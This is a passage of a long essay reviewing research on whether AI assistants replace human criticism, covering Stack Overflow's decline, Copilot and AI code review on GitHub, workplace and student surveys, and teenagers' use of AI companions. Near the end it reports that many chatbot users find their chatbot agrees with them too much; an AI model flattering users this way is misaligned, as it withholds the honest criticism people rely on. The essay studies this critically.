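Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites can't separate ChatGPT's effect from anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. (A different Ibrahim led the three-week trial.) They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice on subjects such as law, money and computer problems with 90 hobby communities over the same months. In the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts asking for practical advice rose by 5.1% relative to posts in the hobby communities, and the margin of error excludes a relative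 fall of more than 3.4%. Automated detectors found too few AI-written posts to hide a fall in human-written ones as large as even the smallest decline that earlier studies had reported for Reddit.

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found false effects as large as the published ones, because some kinds of community were already growing or shrinking faster than others. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 25%. But these existing trends can't explain Stack Overflow's later decline. One group of Reddit communities was shrinking by about 18% a year relative to the hobby groups, which would add up to 45% over three years, while Stack Overflow's yearly total fell by 92% between 2022 and 2025.

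So programmers left Stack Overflow while people went on asking strangers for help on Reddit, at least at first. Ibrahim and Zaki also cite work by Burtch, Lee and Chen, who found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers. Burtch and colleagues suggest that people go to such communities partly for recognition and shared experience, which a chatbot doesn't replace. On Stack Overflow, people got answers but little company, and many newcomers got a rebuke. Its reputation for harshness may explain why programmers left so quickly once they could ask somewhere less embarrassing, as research on what deters people from seeking feedback would predict. That reputation can't explain the timing by itself, since programmers still posted 1.3 million questions there in 2022.

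### Which questions disappeared

Stack Overflow would have lost little of value if the only questions programmers had stopped asking were easy ones. In a working paper described by Knowledge at Wharton, Neha Sharma of the Wharton School and Simin Li of Tulane University studied 9.3 million questions posted on the forum from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as novel if its tags, which name the technologies involved, had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's launch, questions about familiar combinations fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month. Seven months after the launch, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total, the highest share between 2020 and 2023.

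Sharma concludes that the problems left for people are those nobody has solved before. Tags are a rough guide to whether a problem is new, because a programmer can make an ordinary mistake while using an unusual pair of tools. But *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) found a similar trend when it used an AI model to grade 54,600 questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its launch.

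Hard questions on Stack Overflow also became much less frequent, though these shares can suggest otherwise. Combining the shares with the site's question counts gives about 74,000 intermediate and advanced questions a month in 2022 and about 3,100 in December 2025, a fall of about 96%. Sharma's conclusion therefore fits 2023, when her data end, better than it fits the present.

Researchers also disagree about who left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell by only 8% relative to the comparison forums, while posts by people with 1 to 100 earlier posts fell by about 22%. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites another study in which the decline was concentrated among newer users. The disagreement matters because, if beginners left first, the forum lost the people who most needed correcting.

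The records also don't show where the questions went. Many surely went to AI assistants, but programmers also ask each other questions in private channels on Slack and Discord. Someone who has stopped using Stack Overflow might now ask an assistant first and still take what it can't solve to a colleague.

### Lost answers and lost criticism

Most people came to Stack Overflow for an answer, and any criticism was a by-product. Suppose a programmer asks how to store passwords so that her website can email them to users who forget. A helpful reply might supply the code, but a better one would tell her that no website should be able to read its users' passwords, and that she should send a link for choosing a new one. She didn't ask whether her plan was sound, so if she takes the question elsewhere and gets only the code, she won't realize that she missed this criticism.

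If she instead asks how to print a date with the month first, an assistant's correct answer replaces a stranger's correct answer, and she loses no criticism. We can't tell from the total number of questions how many were of each kind. The shift away from basic questions suggests that a good part of the early fall was in questions like this one, but the later fall in harder questions must have included many lost conversations where an expert would have questioned the whole approach.

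Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no change in how many positive and negative votes each post received. They used votes to measure quality, but votes also offer a little evidence of how readily readers expressed disapproval. By that measure, the remaining programmers got about as much disapproval per post as before, though the total across the site fell sharply because there were far fewer posts.

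Critics have been leaving too, with experienced users cutting back more on answering than on asking. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest this is because an answer on a quieter site gets its author less attention. Another explanation, from Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland and reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, is that experts see less reason to share what they know when AI produces answers that look as good as theirs. A programmer who still asks strangers for blunt opinions may therefore find fewer people willing to give them.

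### What free access to Copilot changed

Stack Overflow connects strangers, while records from GitHub, where programmers store code and develop it together, show how people interact with their regular collaborators. In June 2022 GitHub began selling Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types.

Developers who choose to use Copilot may already differ from those who don't. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) got around this problem by using GitHub's own rule for who received Copilot free. GitHub ranked open-source projects, whose code anyone may use, by a secret formula and gave free access to people who maintained projects above a cutoff. Others paid $10 a month after a trial.

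Projects ranked just inside and just outside the line are about equally prominent, and their developers didn't know the formula, so it was close to chance which developers got Copilot free. If developers' habits differ abruptly at the line, free access is the likely cause. This comparison is called a regression discontinuity design. Hoffmann and colleagues started with 187,489 developers, followed weekly from July 2022 to July 2024, and based their main estimates on people ranked within 100 places of the line.

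Free access raised the share of developers' recorded activity that went into coding by 5.4 percentage points and lowered the share that went into project management by 10 points, from about 40%. Project management here includes sorting and assigning bug reports, planning, and reviewing other people's code. The 10-point drop is in the share of activity, but the researchers report that the result also holds for absolute amounts.

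Hoffmann and colleagues also report a 79.3% fall in collaborators. Developers with free access worked in projects that had 17 fewer peers, compared with a baseline of 22. The researchers interpret this as a move from larger projects to smaller ones. A developer who makes that move may keep all her closest collaborators, so the fall doesn't mean that developers stopped talking to four out of five colleagues.

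Some of the detailed results bear more directly on criticism. Developers with free access to Copilot asked others to review their code less often, reviewed fewer proposed changes themselves and seemed to comment less. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that these developers were turning to Copilot for help they would otherwise have sought from people. That is displacement in the sense used here, but much of the lost friction may not have improved anything. Maintainers complain about the time they spend on requests and paperwork, and those with free access closed bug reports faster.

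The size of the effects is hard to believe. Free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot by only about 6 points, from 10% to 16%. If only Copilot users changed their habits, the share of their activity spent on project management must have fallen by about 62 points (10 / 0.16) to bring the average over everyone down by 10 points. But developers spent only 40% of their activity on project management to begin with. Either Copilot use near the line was far higher than these figures, or something else caused part of the difference.

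The direction of the effect is more credible, because Hoffmann and colleagues also found it with other statistical methods and the effect persisted for two years, though it weakened after the first. They had data only on public projects, which they think account for about half of what these developers do. GitHub supported the research financially, and two of the researchers worked for GitHub and its owner, Microsoft.

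### When review is compulsory

A programmer who wants to change a shared project on GitHub usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that someone in charge of the project must accept. Many teams require another person to review it first. On those teams, programmers face criticism whether or not they ask for it, so AI can displace human critics only if the reviewers do less.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists purposes of code review besides finding bugs, including passing on knowledge, introducing newcomers to a project and keeping the team aware of changes. An AI reviewer could catch every bug and still not teach a junior programmer why her team does things a certain way.

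*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. Each project began with human reviewers, then added large language model (LLM) reviewers, which comment on the changed code, and later AI agents, which can also look through the rest of the project and run tools before commenting.

How much human reviewers wrote depended on whether a person or an AI commented first. When a person commented first and an LLM joined in, people wrote a median of four comments, compared with two in reviews without AI. When agents began the review, or several agents took part, they usually inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then added one short comment. In one example a reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project accepted the change, although a critic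 who had trouble testing a fix would normally ask more questions.

The difference may partly reflect the kind of work. Agents started more of the reviews of routine maintenance, which often needs only a short comment. Reviews started by agents were also faster than human-only reviews in most of the projects.

Zhong and colleagues warn that reviews involving AI more often show signs of poor practice. The difference comes mainly from "review buddies", where one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. The rate was 16% for human-only reviews and 53% for those involving agents. This is weaker evidence of poor practice than it sounds, because a team that runs the same bot on every change will have a review buddy by definition, however good the bot is. The researchers reasonably worry that relying heavily on one reviewer narrows the range of opinions, but they didn't measure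 how many bugs got through.

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 project maintainers who began using Copilot's reviewer in 2025 or early 2026 with others who hadn't yet. After adopting it, these maintainers handled 10% more pull requests, with 14% more review comments on each. Pull requests written by people jumped in the first month but later fell below the comparison group's level, while those submitted by automated accounts kept rising. A person still decided whether to accept each change.

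The 14% may include Copilot's own comments, in which case it wouldn't show that people criticised more. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the reviewer, and some may have done so because they expected a surge in submissions. The later fall in human contributions may matter more, because someone who stops submitting code also stops receiving criticism of it, and counting comments per pull request would miss that loss.

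More worryingly, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research projects, human reviewers made fewer comments per thousand changed lines over time, even on code with no trace of AI. If reviewers had simply decided that AI-written code needs less attention, the rate for other code should not have fallen. But some of that other code probably came from AI too, and AI helps people write longer changes, so the rate can fall even if reviewers write as many comments as before.

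People still review AI-written code, too. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, report that 61% of pull requests written by AI agents got no review, but many of those came from projects with few human pull requests to compare them with. In projects that had both kinds, their counts show that people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI, such as an order to fix something, compared with under 2% on human work.

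### How harsh AI reviewers are

AI assistants approve of many personal decisions, but they are more critical when they review code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, over 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. On human-written code, 88% of AI comments named a weakness and proposed a fix without asking a question, compared with 31% of human comments. This suggests that leniency depends a good deal on the job a company builds a model to do, since few teams would pay for a reviewer that praised everything.

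Human reviewers asked more questions than AI reviewers, which rarely asked any. About 31% of the human comments were attempts to understand the code, such as asking why the author had removed something. Such questions can make an author notice a mistake that the reviewer hasn't seen. Another 4–6% of the human comments passed on knowledge about the project.

Programmers also found AI criticism easy to ignore. Between 85% and 87% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended with its first comment. Programmers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Many of the AI suggestions may have been wrong or trivial, or programmers may feel less obliged to satisfy a bot than a colleague who will remember being ignored.

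But AI reviewers made far more suggestions than people did, 88,011 compared with 25,673. Multiplying by the adoption rates gives about 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people, so AI supplied about half of the adopted suggestions in these projects. The adopted AI suggestions added more length and complexity to the code than the human ones did, so they may have been worth less on average.

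*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found no sign, judging by the number of comments, that AI reviewers go easy on code from their own makers' tools. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on pull requests by its own product and 1.49 on those by other AI products, and two of the other three reviewers showed similar gaps. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex, commented about equally on both. Longer or messier changes attract more comments, though, so these averages don't prove that the reviewers are stricter with code from their own makers' tools.

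None of these measures shows how many faults an AI reviewer misses. A bot can leave three harsh comments about variable names and still be lenient about a more serious fault, such as a security hole it misses. To measure leniency properly, researchers would have to give human and AI reviewers the same code with known faults and count what each group missed. Academic peer reviewers also give scores, and Xu and colleagues cite work by Latona and colleagues in which peer reviews written with AI help tended to be more generous.

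### What developers report about reviewing

*The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 415 software practitioners recruited through 56 open-source communities. Among frequent AI users, 25.1% said they now took part in more code reviews, compared with 9.8% of less frequent users. Of the frequent users, 84.3% said AI had not reduced the time they spent reviewing. These are people's impressions, and frequent users may also have different jobs from the others, but the results fit the idea that AI gives human critics more work.

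Reviewers don't always welcome that work. One respondent said she resented spending more time reviewing a colleague's document than she believed the colleague had spent producing it. Others complained that teammates passed on AI output without checking it. If authors rely on reviewers to catch what they could have caught themselves, reviewers may become less careful or less willing to review, and there could be less good criticism even as the number of reviews grows.

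Afroz and colleagues also conclude that communication and collaboration stayed largely unchanged. However, they measured these with four questions, two about meetings and two about email. A programmer who used to ask a nearby colleague "does this look right?" and now asks an assistant would have given the same answers to all four before and after the switch.

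## What workers, students and young people report

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published that December, reports that many now went to Claude first with questions they used to take to colleagues.

### Inside Anthropic

One employee reported asking "way more questions" than before and sending 80–90% of them to Claude. This is one person's guess about their own habits, and because the total went up, it doesn't show how many fewer questions colleagues now get. If all of the questions used to go to colleagues, the total would have to be five to ten times as large for colleagues to get as many as before.

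Another employee said Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%, but called the remaining 20% crucial and still discussed it in person. Taking routine questions to Claude and difficult ones to colleagues works only if people can tell which are difficult. A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might propose. The security engineer had enough experience to see the danger, but a junior colleague might have thought the solution was finished and seen no reason to show it to anyone.

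About half of the interviewees said that collaboration in their team hadn't changed. Some of those who now dealt with colleagues less were pleased, including one who no longer felt bad about taking up other people's time. Others disliked asking a colleague a question and hearing "have you asked Claude?" One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but added that they now got better answers and learned faster. If that is right, the juniors got more help with the questions they knew to ask, but a senior engineer who no longer hears those questions can't correct any misunderstanding behind them.

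For one engineer, AI seems to complement human criticism rather than replace it. The engineer used to need a couple of weeks to build something, schedule meetings about it and revise it, but could now do this in a couple of hours with colleagues in the room giving feedback. Criticism is easier to ask for, and probably easier to give, when the author can fix the problem on the spot. Another employee enjoyed working with Claude because they could give it pickier feedback than they could give a person. If others at the company also hold back with each other, some of the human feedback that Claude replaces wasn't very frank.

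Anthropic is an unusual workplace, and the respondents may not be typical of its staff. The company got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal channels and 64 by messaging 207 employees directly, and it interviewed the first 53 people who responded. It acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The answers weren't anonymous, and the respondents work for the company that makes Claude, so some may have played down its drawbacks. The interviews show that some employees now ask Claude questions they used to ask colleagues, but not how common this is elsewhere.

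The change seems to have continued as the tools improved. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees' work a 'lonely experience'*, quotes Fiona Fung, who leads the teams behind two of Anthropic's AI products. She said work had started to feel lonely because everyone was working with their agents so much. Her team began holding hackathons and pair-programming lunches, and she considers both successful. A company spokesperson said people used to pair up to solve a hard problem and now increasingly do it to see how a colleague uses the new tools. This restores companionship and some learning, but a colleague who comments on how you use an agent isn't necessarily checking what you built with it.

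### Newcomers who are afraid to ask

New employees have more questions than most people at work, and often more reason to worry about how they come across. In *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work*, Zhao describes a study she and three co-authors carried out at the University of Amsterdam. They surveyed, in several rounds, more than 400 people who had joined their employer less than six months earlier.

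Newcomers who mainly wanted to stand out as competent were more likely to ask colleagues for help, which also let them show they were keen to learn. Those who mainly wanted to avoid looking incompetent were more likely to ask AI, because nobody would see them do it. Newcomers who got help from AI finished their work faster, while those who got help from colleagues formed closer bonds and had a stronger sense of belonging.

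These results fit the older theory that people weigh the value of feedback against the embarrassment of asking for it. They don't show that AI replaces feedback from colleagues, because newcomers who fear looking incompetent are also the least likely to have asked a colleague before AI existed. Zhao also reports the direction of each link but not its size, so the two kinds of newcomer may differ only slightly.

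Zhao suggests that newcomers who consult AI before asking colleagues may feel more confident and have more productive conversations with them afterwards, while those who use it instead of asking colleagues may become isolated. Zhao offers this as advice to employers, and the study's reported results don't include how often newcomers did each.

Surveys disagree about how many workers go to AI first. In one that Northern Kentucky University describes, 44% of new hires facing a challenge turned first to AI, 25% to a colleague and 20% to a manager. Even among those who worked entirely on site, 41% went to AI first, so having colleagues nearby made little difference. But in a survey of 1,068 Australian employees by ELMO, which sells personnel software, only one in seven asked AI before a manager or colleague. HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* reports that 42% went to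 a person first and 44% said it depended on the task. New hires may differ from other employees, but the Australians could also choose "it depends". That is probably true for most people, and a survey without that option makes them choose between AI and a person.

### Why workers choose AI over a colleague

Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) draws on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, which included a question about people's "primary reason for choosing to turn to AI over a colleague or manager". The wording of some of the answers below comes from ITPro, a technology news site.

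| Reason | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| AI is available at any hour | 42% |
| It is fast and its work is good | 30% |
| It offers endless ideas | 28% |
| Its capacity has no limit | 23% |
| Fear of human judgement; AI feels more private | 17% |
| Friction with colleagues who get frustrated or impatient | 16% |
| Tired of explaining themselves to colleagues | 15% |
| Not wanting to share credit | 8% |

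Microsoft's conclusion that workers use AI to enhance what colleagues provide, rather than to replace it, doesn't follow from the figures. Microsoft points out that the reasons to do with avoiding people came last, but the shares add up to 179%, so many people must have given more than one reason even though the question asked for the primary one. Depending on how much the groups overlap, between 17% and 56% of workers could have chosen at least one of the last four reasons. At 56%, avoiding colleagues would be a more common motive than round-the-clock availability.

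People may also find it easier to say that they like speed than that they fear being judged. The most popular reason is compatible with displacement, because a worker who asks an assistant at eleven at night might otherwise have asked a colleague in the morning.

"Friction" has a narrower meaning in this survey than in Perry's argument. Workers lose nothing useful by avoiding a colleague's impatience, unless they also miss the colleague's advice. But having to explain a plan can help them find its flaws. If the grant writer had to explain to a colleague how the work would be divided, she might notice that she had budgeted for only one researcher. An assistant needs some explanation too, but it rarely asks why, at least judging by how few questions AI reviewers ask about code.

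Microsoft sells AI assistants, and most newer surveys also come from companies with something to sell. In ELMO's survey, 57% of employees said they asked AI because it was faster, 44% because it was convenient, 44% because it gave better answers and 28% because they didn't want to bother a colleague. The belief that AI gives better answers matters because earlier research found that whether people seek feedback depends more on its perceived value than on its perceived drawbacks. Employees who hold this belief have gained by switching if the answers are better, but may not have if the answers seem better because they are agreeable.

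Tech.co's *Managers, Move Aside. Agentic AI Is Here to Help* reports an Adobe study in which workers were 17 times more likely to ask an AI agent questions they would hesitate to ask their leaders. The article also says that 68% of workers took easy questions to AI and 4% took them to their manager. Since 68 divided by 4 is 17, both figures probably describe the same result, which concerns easy questions from people who already use AI every week. Few of them would have learned much from a manager's criticism of such questions.

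### Help, second opinions and criticism

The grant writer could ask a colleague for help adding a column to her budget spreadsheet, for a second opinion on which of two titles sounds better, or for the criticisms a hostile panel member would make. If she asks an assistant instead, she misses a bit of company over the spreadsheet, but she may not get the grant if the assistant's criticism is too lenient.

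Surveys often group all of these under "questions" or "advice". This can exaggerate the loss, because most questions at work are probably closer to the one about the spreadsheet. But it can also hide a loss, because people who are only asked for help may also offer criticism, as they did on Stack Overflow.

A 2026 survey by MyIQ comes closest to addressing useful friction. According to FM Magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 59% of workers said they asked colleagues for second opinions less often than before they used AI. Among regular users, 74% now asked a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague. Nearly half (46%) said they knew less about how their colleagues think and approach problems. The survey covered ten regions and, by the count in TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions*, nearly 22,500 adults.

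MyIQ's large sample doesn't correct for a leading question. The company sells intelligence tests and brain training, so it benefits if people worry about AI's effect on their thinking. The question also asks people to compare today with a time before they used AI, which may have been years ago. People who have since changed jobs, become more senior or started working from home may attribute the difference to AI because the question mentions it. MyIQ itself cautions that the findings don't establish that AI directly weakens relationships at work.

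People can badly misjudge how AI has changed their work, even when they are paying attention. Anthropic cites a study by the research nonprofit METR in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up on code they knew well. People would surely find it harder to count how often they had asked for a second opinion over several years.

Even if the 59% is accurate, it doesn't describe the whole workforce. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees, in which half used AI in their jobs and 28% used it daily or weekly. If 59% of these daily or weekly users ask for second opinions less often, they make up about 17% of all employees. If 59% of everyone who uses AI at work does so, the share is about 30%. Either would be a considerable change in working life, but both estimates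 depend on MyIQ's survey and apply a result from its international sample to American employees.

A 2026 workplace survey by Gensler, an architecture firm that designs offices, points the other way. According to the marketing agency Brafton, it found that heavy AI users spend less of their time working alone than late adopters do, and collaborate and socialise more with coworkers. Both surveys can be right, because MyIQ asked people how they had changed, while Gensler compared different people at one time. Managers and consultants, for example, may use more AI and also attend more meetings, without AI having made them more sociable. Someone can also spend all day with colleagues and still check her drafts only with a chatbot.

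Other surveys are less directly about criticism. Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* (2025) cites a survey by Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, in which 64% of workers who said AI made them more productive also said they had a better relationship with AI than with their coworkers. Workers could easily report a better relationship with an assistant that is always polite than with a colleague who does them far more good.

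None of these surveys reports how often people ask others to find fault with their work, or how they react when someone does. Microsoft came close when it asked whether workers see AI as a tool that takes commands or as a "thought partner", and 46% chose "thought partner". But its definition covers challenging one's thinking, brainstorming and sparking creativity, so someone who wants ten names for a product gives the same answer as someone who wants her plan criticized. Researchers would learn more by asking about the last time anyone told the respondent that a piece of work was wrong, who it was and whether the respondent had asked, because people remember a particular conversation better than a trend. They could ask the same people again every few months to see whether the answers change as they take up AI.

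### Students who send each other to ChatGPT

Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American research universities between June and October 2024 for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*. Eight used AI daily, seven used it occasionally, and two avoided it. Thirteen said that AI now often came between students who asked each other for help, whether or not they used it themselves. None of the workplace surveys covered this form of displacement.

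One student who had never used ChatGPT would ask friends for a push in the right direction and get code they had generated with AI. Another said that when classmates asked her something, she asked ChatGPT and passed on the answer, and they thanked her for helping so much. A third said that if you admit you are struggling, someone will probably tell you to ask ChatGPT instead.

So a student can ask people for help as often as before and still get an assistant's opinion. A survey of how often she asks for help would not show this change. If her friends don't say where the answer came from, she may think two people have checked her work when no one has. A student whose friends send her away also has less reason to ask them next time. Even someone who refuses to use AI can therefore lose human feedback because of it.

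Some students still saw advantages in their friends. One said that his friends' code differed from his own as handwriting does, whereas "AI will only give you Times New Roman". Seeing a friend solve the same problem another way is a mild form of criticism, because it makes a student wonder whether his own way was the best. Five of the 17 worried that AI made people's work more alike or reduced discussion. Another student found help from friends more comforting but said that if ChatGPT could solve a problem, he and his classmates weren't going to ask each other. He no longer thought asking a friend was worth the time and effort.

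Without being asked, seven students brought up shame or stigma around using AI, including fears that others would think them lazy or stupid. In one seminar where the professor allowed AI, about half the students were afraid to use it in front of the others, though they would use it at home. AI therefore spares students the embarrassment of asking only when they use it in private, and students who hide their use can't easily ask a classmate whether the AI's answer is any good.

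Hou and colleagues' 17 interviews can show that these things happen but not how often. They recruited through computing faculty, student groups and online forums, and asked students directly whether AI had affected their interactions with peers, which may have encouraged them to report changes. Students also tended to see the change in other people. One said that AI had made his peers lazier and less social, but when asked about himself, he said it had affected him "only a little bit" and that he still compared solutions with friends. Students like him may be unusually sociable, or they may overestimate how much their peers have changed.

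One participant had left university for two years and returned to find that "all roads lead to GPT", which she called a culture shock. Because she had missed the gradual change, she could compare student life before and after ChatGPT more clearly than most, though two years away would have changed her circle of friends with or without AI.

### What young people ask AI instead of people

Surveys of teenagers cover companionship more often than feedback, but one includes a question about choosing AI over people. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. *72% of US teens are now using AI companions* (Gülen, 2025) reports that 72% had used an AI companion, which the survey defined as a chatbot for personal conversations. According to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*,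 about a third of these users had discussed important or serious matters with an AI companion instead of real people.

That comes to roughly a quarter of all the teenagers. The words "instead of" make this better evidence of displacement than a question about whether teenagers ask AI for advice. But a teenager who did it once counts the same as one who does it every night, and some of them may have had nobody they could safely tell. Other answers suggest that AI remained secondary to people for most of the teenagers. The Express Tribune reports that half distrusted advice from AI companions, two-thirds found the conversations less satisfying than those with people, and 80% spent more time with real friends. Those aged 13 and 14, who had the least experience of judging advice, trusted the AI's advice more than older teenagers did.

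The November 2026 study by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital is far larger, with about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

The last two figures limit how many companion users could lack a strong in-person friendship. At most 7% of the whole sample lacked one, while 33% used AI as a companion. Even if all of that 7% were companion users, the remaining 26 points would be people with such a friend, so at least 79% of companion users (26 out of 33) had someone nearby whom they could in principle have asked. AI therefore can't mainly be a substitute for friends that young people don't have. They may be using it alongside their friends or in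 place of some conversations with them, and the researchers say they can't tell which from their data. The researchers did conclude that digital friendships add to in-person ones rather than replacing them, but that finding is about human friends people know online.

Small differences in wording give very different impressions of how young people compare AI with people. OnSide, a British youth charity, surveyed 5,035 people aged 11 to 18. Gizmodo's *An Alarming Number of Teens Say They Turn To AI For Company* reports that two in five turned to AI for advice, company or support, and that 20% of these found it easier than talking to a real person. That is about 8% of everyone surveyed. In a study of 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, more than a third of young people had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than *some* of their friends or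 relatives. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) gives this result near the top of the story. The word "some" makes the comparison weak, because nearly everyone has a relative they would rather not confide in, and many people would find a diary easier to confide in too.

In a survey of 1,000 American adults who have significant social or emotional interactions with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, more than a third said their chatbot agrees with them too much (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). The survey, by a research group at Elon University in North Carolina, also found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have such interactions.

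It's less clear whether noticing helps them, since warning labels about sycophancy didn't reduce a chatbot's influence. Someone can know that an assistant flatters people and still believe what it says about her own quarrel. The survey also doesn't show whether the other users had less agreeable chatbots or just hadn't noticed.

### Which way the link with loneliness runs

In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. Gallup's researchers say their findings can't show whether AI affected these people's social lives, whether loneliness led them to AI, or whether something else, such as moving to a new town, explains both.

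The link could be misleading, because it could appear even if AI had no effect on anyone. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely. If 100 of the lonely ones and 230 of the other 800 use AI as a companion, there are 330 users, the same share as in the Gallup study. About 30% of the users are then lonely, compared with about 15% of the non-users.

Now suppose AI companionship ends loneliness for a quarter of the lonely users. That leaves 75 lonely people among the 330, or 23%, still well above 15%. A survey would find users are lonelier even though AI had helped them. Conversely, if sociable people were the first to take up a harmful app, its users could look less lonely than everyone else for quite some time.

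Studies that follow the same people over time can show whether loneliness rose before or after chatbot use did. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study in *Psychological Science* that tracked more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries for 12 months and also recorded major life events. The newspaper takes it as a clear sign that talking to chatbots doesn't make people less lonely. Recording life events helps rule out other explanations, such as a bereavement. But a friendship that slowly cools could lead someone to both loneliness and a chatbot, and it may never appear on a list of major events. The experiment in which people gave up AI for two weeks avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion.

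National trends are even weaker evidence. According to YouGov, the share of Australians who felt lonely fell from 39% in September 2025 to 29% in May 2026, while people used chatbots in increasingly personal ways. These figures don't show that chatbots caused the drop. Only 15% of Australians had ever shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot, so two-thirds of that group would have had to stop being lonely for chatbots to explain all of it.

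Loneliness may also be the wrong thing to measure. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reports on a study in which young people's loneliness, number of friends and closeness to family barely predicted whether they came to depend on AI. Stronger predictors were feeling like a burden to others, feeling unable to be their real selves and feeling that they had no one to turn to. Surveys that ask about loneliness or count friends would miss a young person who has plenty of friends but keeps deciding that her problems aren't worth their time.

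Her friends might well disagree, since people tend to underestimate how kindly others will respond when they reach out. Julia Freeland Fisher, who advised on the study, argues that people build reciprocity by burdening one another. A friend who has listened to your troubles can more easily bring you his own and tell you when you are wrong.

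## Writers and editors, clients and therapists

People who hate to burden their friends can pay an editor or therapist to be frank with them. Editors and therapists learn to tell people unwelcome things in a form they can use, and paying makes this less awkward because the client isn't asking for a favour. But many people can't afford either, and plenty of writers rely on unpaid readers such as friends, classmates and writing groups. An assistant may therefore replace a skilled critic for some people, while others had no critic to replace.

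### What an editor does that a correction tool doesn't

A first-year university student wrote a paragraph about the musicians, television shows and books that the student and a twin both love. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) compares a teacher's feedback on it with feedback from several AI models. The teacher liked the details but asked how they added up to one central idea, and who the essay was for. Google's Gemini flagged several sentences in a row for beginning with "I love". A Llama model recommended more varied sentences, and a Mistral model recommended more details, though the paragraph already had plenty.

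The remarks about the sentences were fair, and the student could have acted on them in five minutes, but the essay would still have lacked a point. A correction tool checks sentences one at a time, while an editor also works out what the writer is trying to do, notices where a reader would get lost or bored, and sometimes questions the whole plan. A correction tool might tidy the grammar of the grant writer's budget section, but an editor would ask who is going to pay the second researcher.

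*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difference on a larger scale. It compares 3,021 comments that 61 American teachers wrote on 448 school essays with comments on student essays from six AI models. Direct corrections, such as changing "their" to "there", appeared in 25% of the teachers' comments and 56% of the models'. Requests for a mechanical fix appeared in 48% and 73%, respectively. The models' comments also included fewer questions and fewer "reader responses", such as "I'm getting lost here on who is speaking!", though these were uncommon among the teachers' comments too.

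A reader who tells a writer "I got lost here" gives her a little of the friction that Perry describes, because she learns how her words affected another person. An assistant can produce the same sentence without anyone having gotten lost.

Tan and colleagues also trained two small models on the teachers' comments. With one training method, 41.5% of the models' comments contained questions, compared with 27% of the teachers'. But the models had not learned when a question was appropriate, and they relied on stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?", which can look like good teaching without helping with the essay in question.

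Good teachers also adapt their comments. They may focus on ideas in a first draft and on style in a later one, and they treat a struggling student differently from a strong one. None of the six models that Almousa and colleagues tested adapted as the teachers did, even though the researchers specified which draft each model was given. However, the study included only three teachers, and its models were well behind current ones.

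### Whom writers ask

Gero, Long and Chilton (2023) interviewed 20 creative writers for *Social Dynamics of AI Support in Creative Writing* between March and August 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Six of them used SudoWrite, a story-writing tool built on a language model. The rest answered questions about imaginary programs that could help as well as a peer or teacher. When describing the support they looked for from people, the writers mostly talked about feedback on drafts.

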